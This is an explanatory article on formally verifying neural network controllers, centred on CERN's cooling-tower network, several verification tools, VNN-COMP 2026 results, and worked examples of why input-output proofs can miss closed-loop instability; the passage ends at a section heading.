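# Verifying neural network controllers: from the network alone to the feedback loop

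## Feedback loops, neural network controllers and formal verification

A neural network controller is a neural network that steers a physical process by computing each command from measurements, such as the speed of a car or the water temperature in a cooling plant. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets a requirement in every case the requirement covers, whereas testing checks only some of those cases. Everett (2021) recounts in *Neural Network Verification in Control* that many of the proof methods for networks come from computer vision and machine learning. Researchers there mostly studied networks in isolation, for example to find out whether a slightly altered image still receives the same label. In a control system, the network's output changes the process and therefore the network's next input. This feedback loop causes much of the difficulty of verifying neural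 network controllers.

### The feedback loop

Cruise control is a familiar feedback loop, and the opening lecture of *ECE 486*, a control systems course at the University of Illinois, uses it to introduce basic terms. The driver sets a speed. A sensor measures the actual speed at the wheels, a processor compares the two values, and a motor moves the throttle. Engineers call the car the plant, meaning the physical process under control. The state is the set of quantities needed, along with future commands, to predict the plant's behavior. Speed alone is enough for a simple model of cruise control, while a quadrotor drone needs twelve numbers for its position, orientation and the rates at which both change. The controller is the rule that turns measurements into commands.

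Without the sensor, an engineer could calculate in advance which throttle angle gives 100 km/h and hold the throttle there. This is open-loop control, and it works badly because the number of passengers varies, roads have hills, and nobody has an exact model of the engine and tyres. Feedback compensates for this incomplete knowledge by repeatedly measuring the speed and adjusting the throttle. The plant and controller then form a closed loop, in which each command changes the speed and the controller bases its next command on the new speed.

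A digital controller reads the state at fixed intervals, called control periods, and each time computes one command, which it holds constant until the next reading. This scheme is called sample-and-hold. With a control period of 20 milliseconds, a car at 108 km/h travels 60 centimetres between readings, and the controller does not react to anything that happens in that time. If x(k) is the state at the k-th reading and u(k) is the command, the plant model is a rule x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) and the controller is a rule u(k) = π(x(k)). Substituting the second into the first gives the closed loop as a single rule, x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k))).

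For a classical controller, that combined rule is sometimes simple enough to settle by hand. Ignore air drag and engine lag, and let e(k) be the desired speed minus the measured speed. A proportional controller opens the throttle beyond its cruising position by K·e(k), where K is a number that the engineer chooses. If each unit of extra throttle adds b to the speed within one control period, the next error is

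e(k+1) = (1 − bK)·e(k).

The error dies away exactly when bK lies between 0 and 2, as long as the throttle does not hit its stop. This condition establishes stability, which here means that the loop settles at its target. It also determines robustness, which is how much error in the model the loop can tolerate. If an engineer chooses K so that bK = 0.5 for the assumed b, the loop stays stable until the true b reaches four times the assumed value. Extra passengers lower b, which only slows the correction. Monotonicity, the property that a larger error always brings a stronger correction, follows from K being positive.

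### Why engineers use networks as controllers

Many plants are nonlinear, so the same command has different effects in different states, and a single number K does not work in all of them. Neural networks can represent nonlinear rules. Everett dates the first work on using them for control to the 1960s, and a wave of interest in nonlinear plants to the 1980s and 1990s. *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2023) studies a controller for a cooling tower at the particle physics laboratory CERN and gives two further advantages of networks. They are fast, and engineers can train them from data without knowing the plant's equations.

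A more specific reason is model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller uses a model of the plant to predict the next N steps. In every control period it searches for the sequence of commands that minimises a total cost,

l(x₀, u₀) + … + l(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + V(x_N),

where l is the cost of each step and V the cost of the final state, subject to the plant model and to limits on states and commands. The controller applies only the first command of the best sequence, waits for the next measurement and solves the problem again. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, attribute the wide use of MPC to its near-optimal behaviour and its ability to respect such limits. The price is an optimisation problem in every control period, which Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Networks for Fast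 Optimisation in Model Predictive Control*, call the main challenge in deploying it.

Exact model predictive control (MPC) can be far too slow for a machine such as an impact wrench. The hammer inside the tool strikes up to 40 times a second, and the controller needs a new torque command every millisecond. Benazet, Ricca and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool*, found that one exact MPC solution took an average of 115.9 milliseconds, even on a desktop processor. They then solved 1.5 million cases offline and trained a network to reproduce the answers. On the same processor the network took 0.24 milliseconds on average, although its slowest evaluation took 1.64 milliseconds, which exceeded the one-millisecond limit. The whole controller later ran at 1,000 commands a second on an embedded microcontroller connected to a real wrench.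 De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, report a similar gain for a controller that swings up and balances a pendulum on a rotating arm. Exact MPC produced 1.4 commands a second, and the controller with the network produced 1,000.

Neural network controllers can run on hardware with little memory. *Efficient representation and approximation of model predictive control laws via deep learning* (2018) describes two networks on a low-cost microcontroller with 32 kB of memory, where one evaluation took 1.6 and 3.8 milliseconds, respectively. In *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026) present even smaller networks, which balance a pole on a cart or fly a quadrotor. They were found by evolutionary search rather than trained to imitate MPC, occupy 0.5 to 7.5 kB, and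 use less than 2.6% of the control period. For linear plants with quadratic costs, engineers can also compute the exact MPC rule in advance and store it as a table of regions with one linear formula each. But as Alsmeier and colleagues point out, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. The computation needed to evaluate a network depends only on its size.

Engineers lose the guarantee in the exchange. A network that imitates MPC is never exact, so its command differs from the MPC command by an error that varies from state to state, and De Baecke and colleagues note that plain imitation does not ensure that the original limits still hold. The network also has no counterpart to the rule that bK must lie between 0 and 2. The wrench network has five layers of 50 neurons and more than ten thousand adjustable numbers, none of which means anything to an engineer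 on its own. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues write that control engineers remain reluctant to use networks in critical installations because stability, monotonicity and robustness are provable for classical controllers but not yet fully for networks.

### From tests to proofs

Most of the work on verification concerns feedforward networks, in which values pass from the input through a series of layers to the output and never back. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The most common choice is relu(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with 0. For a whole network with L hidden layers, input x and output u, this gives

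h₀ = x,  h_{i+1} = relu(W_i h_i + b_i) for i = 0, …, L−1,  u = W_L h_L + b_L,

where the matrices W_i hold the weights and the vectors b_i the constants.

Once we know which neurons are on and which are off, the network is a linear formula. Analysis is difficult because there can be so many on-off patterns. A network of 32 neurons allows up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, although many never occur. Everett notes that exact analysis of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in all cases.

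Testing avoids this difficulty by running the network on a sample. Benazet and colleagues simulated 35,000 runs of their wrench controller and compared the network with exact MPC at every step. In 97.99% of the runs, the difference stayed below 2% of the output range throughout. This gave them a statistical guarantee that, with 99% confidence, at least 97.1% of all runs with starting states drawn in the same way would pass. The guarantee is stronger than a handful of trial runs could provide, but about 700 of the simulated runs failed the criterion. The guarantee also doesn't cover any one particular starting state, or a tool whose starting states follow a different distribution.

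A formal proof covers every input in a given set. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for control engineers, uses the toy function relu(2x − 1) + 3. If x can be any number from 0 to 1, three steps of arithmetic are enough to bound the output for all of these infinitely many inputs: 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, relu turns the negative values into 0, and adding 3 gives a result between 3 and 4.

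The same arithmetic can also give bounds that are too wide. For y = x − relu(x), with x between −1 and 1, the first term lies between −1 and 1 and the second between 0 and 1, so the arithmetic gives bounds of −2 and 1 for y. But y never rises above 0, because the two terms cancel when x is positive. The bounds are too wide because the calculation treats the terms as independent. The interval from −2 to 1 is an over-approximation, a set that contains all true behaviours and possibly some that cannot occur.

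Verification tools return one of three verdicts, and this small function can produce all of them:

- **Proved.** The property "y is at most 2" holds, because the whole interval lies below 2.
- **Falsified.** The property "y is at least −0.5" fails, because x = −1 gives y = −1. Such a concrete input is a counterexample, and an engineer can run the network on it to confirm the failure.
- **Unknown.** The property "y is at most 0.5" is true, but the interval reaches up to 1, so the calculation cannot confirm it, and no counterexample exists.

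An unknown verdict means that the method could not settle the question in the time it had, which is not evidence that the network is faulty. A method is sound if it never calls a false property proved. Over-approximation is sound because the computed set contains every output that can occur. A method is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a real counterexample. The interval calculation is sound but not complete, since it failed to prove "y is at most 0.5" even though the property is true. Splitting the input range often helps. On the pieces from −1 to 0, from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1, the same arithmetic gives upper limits of 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which together prove the property. The alpha-beta-CROWN verifier that Li and colleagues describe computes tighter limits and splits the problem in a similar way, processing tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

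### Input-output and closed-loop properties

Properties of a controller come in two kinds. An input-output property describes a single evaluation of the network. For example, for every water temperature between 20 and 25 °C, the network sets the fan to between 60% and 100% of full speed. A closed-loop property describes how the combined state of the plant and controller evolves over time, such as the requirement that the water temperature never goes above 60 °C from any permitted starting state.

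Fink, Adiego and colleagues wrote the distinction in symbols in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (2025). An input-output property says that if x lies in a set X, then the output f(x) lies in a set Y. This formula does not include the plant. The closed-loop property above says that x(t) lies in a safe set for all times t, where each x(t) depends on the one before. Fink and colleagues call the first kind of property static and the second temporal. Others call input-output properties "open-loop", which is unrelated to open-loop control, where an input such as a throttle angle is worked out in advance.

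### A loop with two neurons

One state and two neurons are enough to show both kinds of property at work. The plant is

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k),

where x is the deviation from the target and u the command. With u = 0 the deviation grows by 20% in every control period. From 0.5 it goes to 0.6, 0.72 and 0.864, and after ten periods it has passed 3. Any deviation other than exactly zero grows without limit, so this plant needs a controller.

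The controller is the network

u = 1 − relu(x + 1) + relu(x − 1),

which has a single hidden layer. Working through the ranges of x shows what it computes:

| State x | relu(x + 1) | relu(x − 1) | Command u |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| from −1 to 1 | x + 1 | 0 | −x |
| above 1 | x + 1 | x − 1 | −1 |

Two neurons allow four on-off patterns, but only three occur, because x − 1 cannot be positive while x + 1 is negative. The network outputs −x, limited to the range from −1 to 1. The output opposes the deviation in proportion to its size until it reaches the limit, much as a real motor's would.

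For x between −1 and 1 the command is −x, and the closed loop becomes

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − x(k) = 0.2x(k).

A deviation of 0.5 now shrinks to 0.1, then to 0.02 and 0.004. The factor 0.2 applies only within that range, because outside it the command stops growing with the deviation.

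## Checking the network alone: CERN's cooling tower controller

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN needs cold water for its cryogenics and air handling, and cooling towers carry the heat away. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues checked a neural network that engineers had trained to control these towers. The study is a good introduction to how verification tools work because the network has only 32 hidden neurons and the team checked the same properties with several kinds of tool. It also illustrates the difficulty of specifying those properties correctly, which faster tools do not remove.

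### The tower and its controller

Hot water enters a tower at the top and outside air enters at the bottom. In ventilation mode, nozzles spray the water downwards while a fan drives air through the tower. In showering mode, the water still falls through the nozzles, but the fan is off and a natural draught cools it. In bypass mode, the water skips the nozzles. The controller chooses the mode and the fan speed. It has to keep the outlet water within strict temperature limits while using as little energy as possible.

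CERN had an MPC design for this task, but MPC needs a lot of memory and computing power for a programmable logic controller (PLC), the rugged industrial computer that runs such plants. The engineers therefore trained a network to imitate the MPC controller and automatically translated the network into the programming language of a Siemens PLC. CERN has more than 3,000 PLCs, according to Fernández Adiego's slides, *Formal verification of critical PLC programs and neural network controllers at CERN*.

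The network's inputs are the supply temperature, the outlet temperature and the wet-bulb temperature of the air, which depends on humidity as well as heat. It has four hidden layers of eight ReLU neurons and outputs the fan speed and a score for each of the three modes. A softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the controller selects the mode with the highest number. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe the network as a preliminary version that later work would improve.

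### Writing down an input-output property

An input-output property requires f(x) to lie in a set Y for every x in a set X. For the cooling tower, X is a box in which the first temperature lies between 20 and 25 °C, the second between 23 and 27 °C, and the third between 8 and 21 °C. Y can involve several outputs at once. For example, if the fan must run at 60% to 100% of full speed in ventilation mode, Y contains every output in which the mode is not ventilation or the speed is between 60% and 100%.

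Most tools search for a counterexample, an x in X whose output lies outside Y, or show that none exists. A file in VNN-LIB, the standard format for such questions, lists the conditions that a counterexample must meet, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The answer "sat" (satisfiable) means that such an input exists, and "unsat" means that the property holds.

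Fernández Adiego shows one of the CERN files. Six inequalities describe the box of temperatures, and two more require the ventilation score to be at least as high as each of the other two. The answer "sat" therefore means that the network can select ventilation.

The two-neuron network from the previous section, u = 1 − relu(x + 1) + relu(x − 1), is small enough to check by hand with each method. Suppose that the motor accepts no command above 1 and that x lies between −2 and 2. We then need to prove that u is at most 1 for every x in this range. This is true, but with no margin, because u equals 1 for all x from −2 to −1. Simple interval arithmetic cannot prove it, because the first relu term lies between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 1, which shows only that u lies between −2 and 2.

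### The methods in the CERN study

Set propagation passes the whole set of inputs through the network, layer by layer. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used nnenum, an open-source verifier from Stony Brook University. It stores each set as a linear formula and linear inequalities that define where the formula applies, a representation called a star set. Weighted sums change only the formula. A relu neuron is harder to handle if its input can be positive or negative within the set. In that case, nnenum can split the set in two, with the neuron on in one piece and off in the other.

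For the two-neuron network, this gives three pieces, on which u is 1, −x or −1, as in the earlier table. The largest output on any piece is 1, so the property holds. In a larger network, the number of pieces can grow very quickly, so nnenum also uses coarser over-approximations, which can settle many questions with fewer cuts.

An SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) takes a list of logical and arithmetic conditions and searches for values that meet all of them. The CERN study used Z3, a solver from Microsoft Research. Each neuron becomes an equation with two cases, on and off. The last item on the list is the negation of the property, which for the two-neuron network is u > 1. The solver then works through the cases:

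- If both neurons are off, u = 1, which contradicts u > 1.
- If only the first is on, u = −x, so x would have to be below −1, where the first neuron is off.
- If both are on, u = −1.
- If only the second is on, x would have to be at most −1 and also above 1.

Every case ends in a contradiction, so the answer is "unsat", which proves the property. If the limit had been 0.9 instead of 1, the first case would have produced a counterexample such as x = −2. Solvers save work by recording why a combination of cases failed and skipping other combinations that contain the same conflict.

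Both of these methods check a translation of the network. PLCverif, which CERN first released internally in 2019 (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, *PLCverif*, 2022), starts from the program that the PLC runs. It converts the program into a graph whose arrows represent instructions and the conditions for executing them. The engineer states the property as an assertion, a condition that must be true whenever the program reaches it. PLCverif simplifies the graph and passes it to a model checker, a program that explores every possible execution.

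The cooling tower study used CBMC, a bounded model checker for C code. CBMC treats the three temperatures as unknown whole numbers in tenths of a degree, so the first temperature, between 20.0 and 25.0 °C, can be any value from 200 to 250. It replaces each loop in the program with a fixed number of copies of the loop's body, converts the resulting loop-free code into one logical formula, and uses a solver to check whether any input violates an assertion. The network's loops run at most eight times, so nine copies cover them completely.

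A PLC also repeats its whole program endlessly, reading the sensors, computing and setting its outputs in each cycle. The team copied this outer loop twice, which let them compare two consecutive cycles. But the model doesn't include the cooling tower, so CBMC can choose the temperatures in the second cycle regardless of what the fan did in the first.

This route is appealing because it covers the code itself. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out that software verifiers can account for rounding and other low-level details of an implementation, which can differ from the mathematical model of the network.

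The fourth method was exhaustive testing. With temperatures in steps of a tenth of a degree, the box contains 51 × 41 × 131 = 273,921 combinations, few enough to test them all.

### Six properties and what the tools found

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues checked six properties. The times below are in seconds. The first two rows cover several separate questions and give the mean and standard deviation. A dash means the method could not check the property.

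| Property | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode reachability | 4,932 ± 5,908 | 454 ± 88 | under 1 | yes |
| Fan speed reachability | 6,162 ± 5,909 | 1,741 ± 1,588 | under 1 | yes |
| Fan speed constraint | 2,469 | 1,049 | – | yes |
| Monotonicity | 144 | 727 | under 1 | yes |
| Softmax overflow | 11 | – | – | no |
| Robustness | 3,517 | 2,820 | – | yes |

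Five of the six checks produced counterexamples, and some of these are welcome results. Fernández Adiego separates properties that help engineers understand the network from properties whose counterexamples represent problems.

Mode reachability belongs to the first kind. It means that for each mode (ventilation, showering and bypass), some combination of temperatures makes the network select it. For each mode, the team asserted that it never occurs and had the tool refute the assertion by finding a counterexample, which is a set of temperatures for which the network does select the mode. In this check a counterexample is the desired result, because a mode that the controller never uses would probably be a design error. "Reachability" here refers to the outputs of a single evaluation, whereas in the analysis of feedback loops it refers to the states that a plant can get into over time.

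Fan speed reachability works in the same way for four ranges: 0–20%, 20–60%, 60–80% and 80–100%. A witness between 20% and 60% would need an explanation, because the fan should run at 60% or more in ventilation mode and is off in showering mode. The published results give a single "yes" for all four ranges together.

The fan speed constraint is a real requirement. The team found a counterexample to it, a set of temperatures for which the network selects ventilation but sets the fan below 60% or above 100%.

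In the study, monotonicity means that the network stays in ventilation mode when all the temperatures rise. More heat should not make the controller stop using the fan. The study reports a counterexample, which an operator could easily recognise as a fault.

The softmax overflow property concerns the code and requires that no softmax output be negative. Softmax divides an exponential by a sum of exponentials, so its outputs are always positive in exact arithmetic. A negative output would mean that a number had grown too large for the PLC's memory format. PLCverif proved the property in 11 seconds.

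Robustness means that a slight change in the inputs does not change the mode. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use the counterexamples to locate the borders between modes, so an engineer can judge whether the network switches modes in sensible places.

### Do the formulas match the descriptions?

A verification tool checks only the formula it is given, so if that formula differs from what the engineer meant, even a correct proof can support a wrong conclusion. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues print the assertions they gave to PLCverif, and several do not match their descriptions.

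The clearest mismatch is in the fan speed constraint. The other five assertions have the form "NOT (unwanted situation)", but this one has no NOT. Read literally, it requires the network to select ventilation for every input and always to run the fan outside its permitted range. A perfect controller would violate that assertion, so a counterexample to it would not show a fault in the network. The omission may be a misprint. The team replayed a counterexample to this property in a simulator and reported a real fault, which suggests that at least one tool had the intended formula. The C code given to CBMC is public, in the archive *Verification of a neural network controller encoded on a PLC program* (2023), and the printed assertion should be compared with it before any conclusion is drawn about the result.

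Units and labels raise similar questions. The fan speed constraint assertion uses the limits 0.6 and 1, as if full speed were 1. The fan speed reachability assertions compare the same variable with limits such as 20, as if full speed were 100. If the network's output is a fraction, every ordinary speed lies "between 0 and 20". Ventilation is also mode 0 in the fan speed constraint but mode 2 in the monotonicity assertion. Unless the code renumbers the modes between the two, one of these assertions checks the wrong mode.

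The monotonicity assertion has a deeper problem, which correct labels would not solve. In words, it says:

if the first temperature is above 23.6 °C, the second above 23.0 °C and the third above 14.1 °C, the mode is 2.

This assertion covers a single region of inputs, about 14% of the 273,921 combinations, in which the mode must not vary. Monotonicity is a condition on pairs of inputs. If the network selects ventilation at one set of temperatures, it must also select it whenever all the temperatures are higher. A switch from ventilation at 21, 24 and 12 °C to bypass at 22, 25 and 13 °C would break monotonicity but not the assertion, because both points lie outside the region. Fernández Adiego's slides contain a third version, which does compare two inputs but concerns whether the fan ever runs faster at a lower temperature than at a higher one, not which mode the network selects.

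To check true monotonicity, a tool has to evaluate the network twice within one question. *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference* (Manino, 2026) describes this as a product of inputs. For the cooling tower, the question would have six input temperatures and 64 neurons instead of three and 32. The original VNN-LIB format could not express this directly, but version 2.0, released in 2026, can. Ladner and colleagues report on 50 such questions about networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50, so a network may not be monotonic even when its task suggests it should be.

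The robustness assertion compares the mode in one PLC cycle with the mode in the previous cycle. The printed code keeps each temperature within its overall range but does not limit how much it may change between cycles. Without such a limit, the tool can compare any two inputs, so every network that uses more than one mode fails the check. A limit would make the check more informative, but a network with several modes must switch somewhere, so there would still be counterexamples near the borders between modes. To write a requirement that a good controller can meet, an engineer would choose particular operating points and require the mode to stay the same within a small distance of each.

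Even the one property that was proved covers less than its name suggests. In standard floating-point arithmetic, an exponential that grows too large becomes "infinity", and infinity divided by infinity gives "not a number". Neither counts as less than zero, so a proof that no softmax output is negative does not rule out this common kind of overflow. A better assertion would require every output to be a number between 0 and 1.

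These mismatches are easy mistakes to make when translating a sentence into code, not faults in Z3, CBMC or nnenum. An engineer can't detect them from a tool's verdict. A simple precaution is to test each assertion on an input whose right answer the engineer already knows.

### Speed, flexibility and replay

nnenum answered every question it could handle in less than a second, while PLCverif often needed more than an hour. But nnenum also required the most preparation. The team had to copy the network's weights by hand from the PLC code into another format. They removed the softmax function, which nnenum did not support. This is harmless for the choice of mode, since softmax never changes which score is highest. They also had to split the network in two, because nnenum accepted only one of the two results at a time. It therefore could not check the fan speed constraint, which involves both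 the mode and the speed.

PLCverif was the only tool that could express all six properties, and it needed no translation. Z3 was in between, both in how many properties it could express and in how much translation it needed. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recommend using PLCverif as long as it is fast enough, then switching to a specialised network verifier and checking that tool's results in a simulator.

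Exhaustive testing did better than this ranking might suggest. All 273,921 tests together took 288 seconds and covered every property, while Z3 took longer than that on each row of the table. For readings in steps of a tenth of a degree, the result is as conclusive as a proof because the tests cover every case. Exhaustive testing also finds every counterexample rather than just one.

Exhaustive testing becomes impractical when the inputs are finer or more numerous. In steps of a hundredth of a degree, the same box contains about 261 million combinations, which would take more than three days to test at the same speed. A fourth input with 100 possible values would increase the original 288 seconds to eight hours, and a fifth would increase it to about a month. The size of the network hardly matters for exhaustive testing, whereas Z3 and PLCverif slow down as the network grows. For a controller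 with two or three coarse inputs, an engineer should consider exhaustive testing before anything more elaborate.

The team confirmed counterexamples by replaying them. They loaded the original PLC program into Siemens' controller simulator, set the three temperatures to the values from the tool, and looked at the resulting mode and fan speed. For the fan speed constraint, the simulated PLC reproduced the violation, so the fault was in the network and not a side effect of translation. (The study credits this counterexample to nnenum, but by its own account nnenum could not check the property, so PLCverif or Z3 is the more likely source.)

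Ladner and colleagues describe a similar rule for VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers. When a tool reports a counterexample, the organisers run the network on that input with a fixed reference program. The input must meet the stated conditions exactly. If the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Running the network on individual inputs cannot confirm a proof that covers infinitely many of them.

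### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also tried the verifier α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), but stopped because of compatibility and reproducibility problems. α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation with branch and bound, the techniques on which today's fastest tools are based.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, carries only a lowest and a highest number through the network. α,β-CROWN carries linear formulas instead. Suppose that a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number m. On that range,

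a·z ≤ relu(z) ≤ m(z − l)/(m − l)

for any slope a between 0 and 1. The upper line connects the two ends of the relu curve, and the lower line passes through its corner. The bounds remain formulas in terms of the network's inputs, so terms that cancel in the network can also cancel in the bounds.

For the two-neuron network with x between −2 and 2, the input of the first neuron lies between −1 and 3 and that of the second between −3 and 1. An upper bound on u needs the lower line for the first neuron, which enters with a minus sign, and the upper line for the second:

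u ≤ 1 − a(x + 1) + (x + 2)/4.

The bound depends on a. With a = 0 or a = 1, the right-hand side can be as large as 2, which is no better than interval arithmetic. With a = 1/4, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 1.25 everywhere. The α in the tool's name refers to these adjustable slopes, which the tool tunes by gradient ascent, improving them in small steps.

A bound of 1.25 does not yet prove that u is at most 1, so the tool moves on to branch and bound. It picks a neuron that could be on or off and treats the two cases separately. If the first neuron of the example is on, x is at least −1 and relu(x + 1) is exactly x + 1. The input of the second neuron now lies between −2 and 1, so its upper line is tighter:

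u ≤ −x + (x + 1)/3.

This is largest at x = −1, where it equals 1. If the first neuron is off, x is at most −1, the second neuron is also off, and u = 1. u stays within the limit in both branches, so a single split completes the proof.

In a large network, the tool keeps splitting only the branches whose bounds are still too loose. The β in its name refers to the technique that builds the on-off conditions of earlier splits into the bounds. Once every neuron in a branch is fixed, the network is linear there and needs no approximation. Branch and bound is therefore complete for relu networks in principle, though in practice it may run out of time.

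### How large a network can the tools check in 2026?

The verification competition VNN-COMP gives the best current picture of how these tools perform. In 2026, 13 tools attempted 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition, on hardware of equal cost and with a time limit for each question. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN came first, settling 3,164 questions (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A new tool called vibecheck, which two developers at Stony Brook built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108. nnenum, which was very fast on the cooling tower controller, settled 1,378 and finished eleventh.

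The results of α,β-CROWN on five of the benchmarks show what makes a question hard:

| Benchmark | Adjustable numbers in the network | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Steering an aircraft on a taxiway | 203,000 | 60 of 60 |
| Image classifier VGG16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifier for Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
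| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network caused no failures, partly because some of its questions allow only a few pixels to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but contain more complicated operations than relu, and their designers left out the questions that a basic method could already answer. Difficulty also depends on how many inputs can vary, how wide their ranges are and how narrowly the property holds.

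The first two rows matter most for engineers. Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 neurons, roughly nine times as many neurons as the cooling tower network. When researchers first posed these questions, answering them took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per question, and α,β-CROWN answered many of them in about two seconds. Computing time is no longer the main obstacle to checking input-output properties of ReLU controllers with a few inputs.

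Relying on a single tool is still risky, because a method can be sound on paper while the program that implements it contains errors. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, yet eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, nnenum gave 58, and a tool called Agate gave 955. A late software bug contributed to Agate's total.

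Some errors may go unnoticed. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, 77 more than the overall winner, and no other tool found a counterexample to any of them. But the benchmark's designers had removed most of the questions with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. A longer-term remedy, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. Until that is routine, running two independent tools on a critical property is a reasonable safeguard.

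The VNN-COMP competition mainly covers networks on their own. Sasaki (2026) describes a separate competition category for closed loops and calls the two complementary.

### What became of the controller

The network was meant to replace the MPC controller at the cooling towers, but Fink and Fernández Adiego (2023) describe it as "NOT DEPLOYED YET" in *Functional Safety, Formal methods and Neural Networks at BE-ICS*, slides from CERN's industrial controls group. The slides are dated 2023 but list papers accepted for 2024, so the remark may be from somewhat later. CERN's verification work has since extended to other networks. In *Neural Network Robustness Verification for Control Systems at CERN*, Fink presents a case study of a network that classifies time series for the alignment of crystal collimators, devices that steer stray particles out of the accelerator's beam.

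As future work, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues listed using counterexamples to improve the network and verifying closed-loop properties. The tower's main requirement, that the outlet water stays within its temperature limits, is a closed-loop property. None of the six properties covers it, because the outlet temperature is an input to the network, and its response to the fan depends on the tower.

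## Why a network that passes its checks can still fail in the loop

An engineer might hope to conclude from input-output properties like those in the CERN study that the whole loop is safe, using an argument like this:

1. For every input in the permitted range, the network's command is acceptable.
2. The loop applies only commands that the network computes from inputs in that range.
3. Therefore the loop applies only acceptable commands.
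4. Therefore the loop is safe.

A verifier can prove the first statement. The second may be false, because the plant can carry the state out of the range the engineer checked. If both are true, the third follows. The fourth follows only if "acceptable" means that the command, together with all the commands after it, keeps this plant safe. Engineers often take the condition from experience or an actuator's data sheet instead of deriving it from the plant.

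### A bounded, correctly signed, monotone network

The two-neuron network outputs −x, limited to the range from −1 to 1, and the plant is x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k). For every real number x, the network has three properties that a reviewer might well ask for. Its command never exceeds the motor's limit of 1, it always opposes the deviation, and it is monotone, so a larger deviation never brings a weaker correction.

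From x = 6 the network commands −1, and the next state is 1.2 · 6 − 1 = 6.2. The states after that are 6.44 and 6.73, and after ten periods the deviation has passed 11. For any x above 1, the loop follows the rule x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 1, which we can rewrite as

x(k+1) − 5 = 1.2·(x(k) − 5).

The distance from 5 therefore grows by 20% every period. If the loop starts above 5, its state grows without bound. If it starts at 4, the state falls to 3.8, 3.56 and 3.27, and reaches 0.14 after nine periods.

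At x = 6, the plant adds 1.2 to the deviation in one period and the motor can remove at most 1, so no controller could stop the deviation from growing. The critical value of 5 comes from the plant's growth rate and the motor's limit. If the deviation grew by 10% per period instead of 20%, the critical value would be 10. If it shrank by 10% per period on its own, the loop would settle from every starting state. A verifier that receives only the network would return the same three proofs in all these cases.

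A command with the right sign can also be too large. If engineers fit a motor three times as strong, the plant becomes x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + 3u(k), and near the target the loop becomes x(k+1) = −1.8x(k). A deviation of 0.1 then becomes −0.18, 0.32 and −0.58 over the next three steps, because each command pushes in the right direction but much too hard.

### A delay of one reading

The calculations so far assume that a command takes effect the instant the controller reads the state, but real computers need time to evaluate the network. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) models this delay by having the controller read the state at the start of one period and the plant receive the resulting command at the start of the next. The computation then only has to finish within one period.

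For the two-neuron network, this delay changes the loop near the target to

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − x(k−1).

If the last two readings were 0 and 0.5, the following states are 0.6, 0.22, −0.34, −0.62, −0.41, 0.13 and 0.57. The loop swings back and forth without settling. To see why, we can look for solutions of the form x(k) = zᵏ, which requires

z² − 1.2z + 1 = 0.

The roots are z = 0.6 ± 0.8i. A solution dies away if the modulus of the roots, their distance from zero in the complex plane, is below 1, and grows if it is above 1. Here the modulus is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the swings keep their size indefinitely, and each swing lasts about 6.8 periods. From this start the deviation never exceeds 0.625, so the safety requirement "x stays between −1 and 1" is met, but the stability requirement is not.

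Without the delay, the same network shrinks the deviation to a fifth in every period, and a slightly stronger network, with u = −1.1x near the target, would shrink it to a tenth. With the delay, the stronger network is worse, because the loop's roots then have a modulus of about 1.05 and the swings grow. An engineer therefore cannot tell from the network alone which controller is better.

Fink and colleagues give three reasons why a closed-loop property cannot always be reduced to an input-output property: feedback effects, delayed consequences and instability. Instability is easy to calculate for a system with one state and a controller with two neurons. Delayed consequences are harder to foresee, and a study of aircraft collision avoidance contains several examples.

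### ACAS Xu and a property that holds

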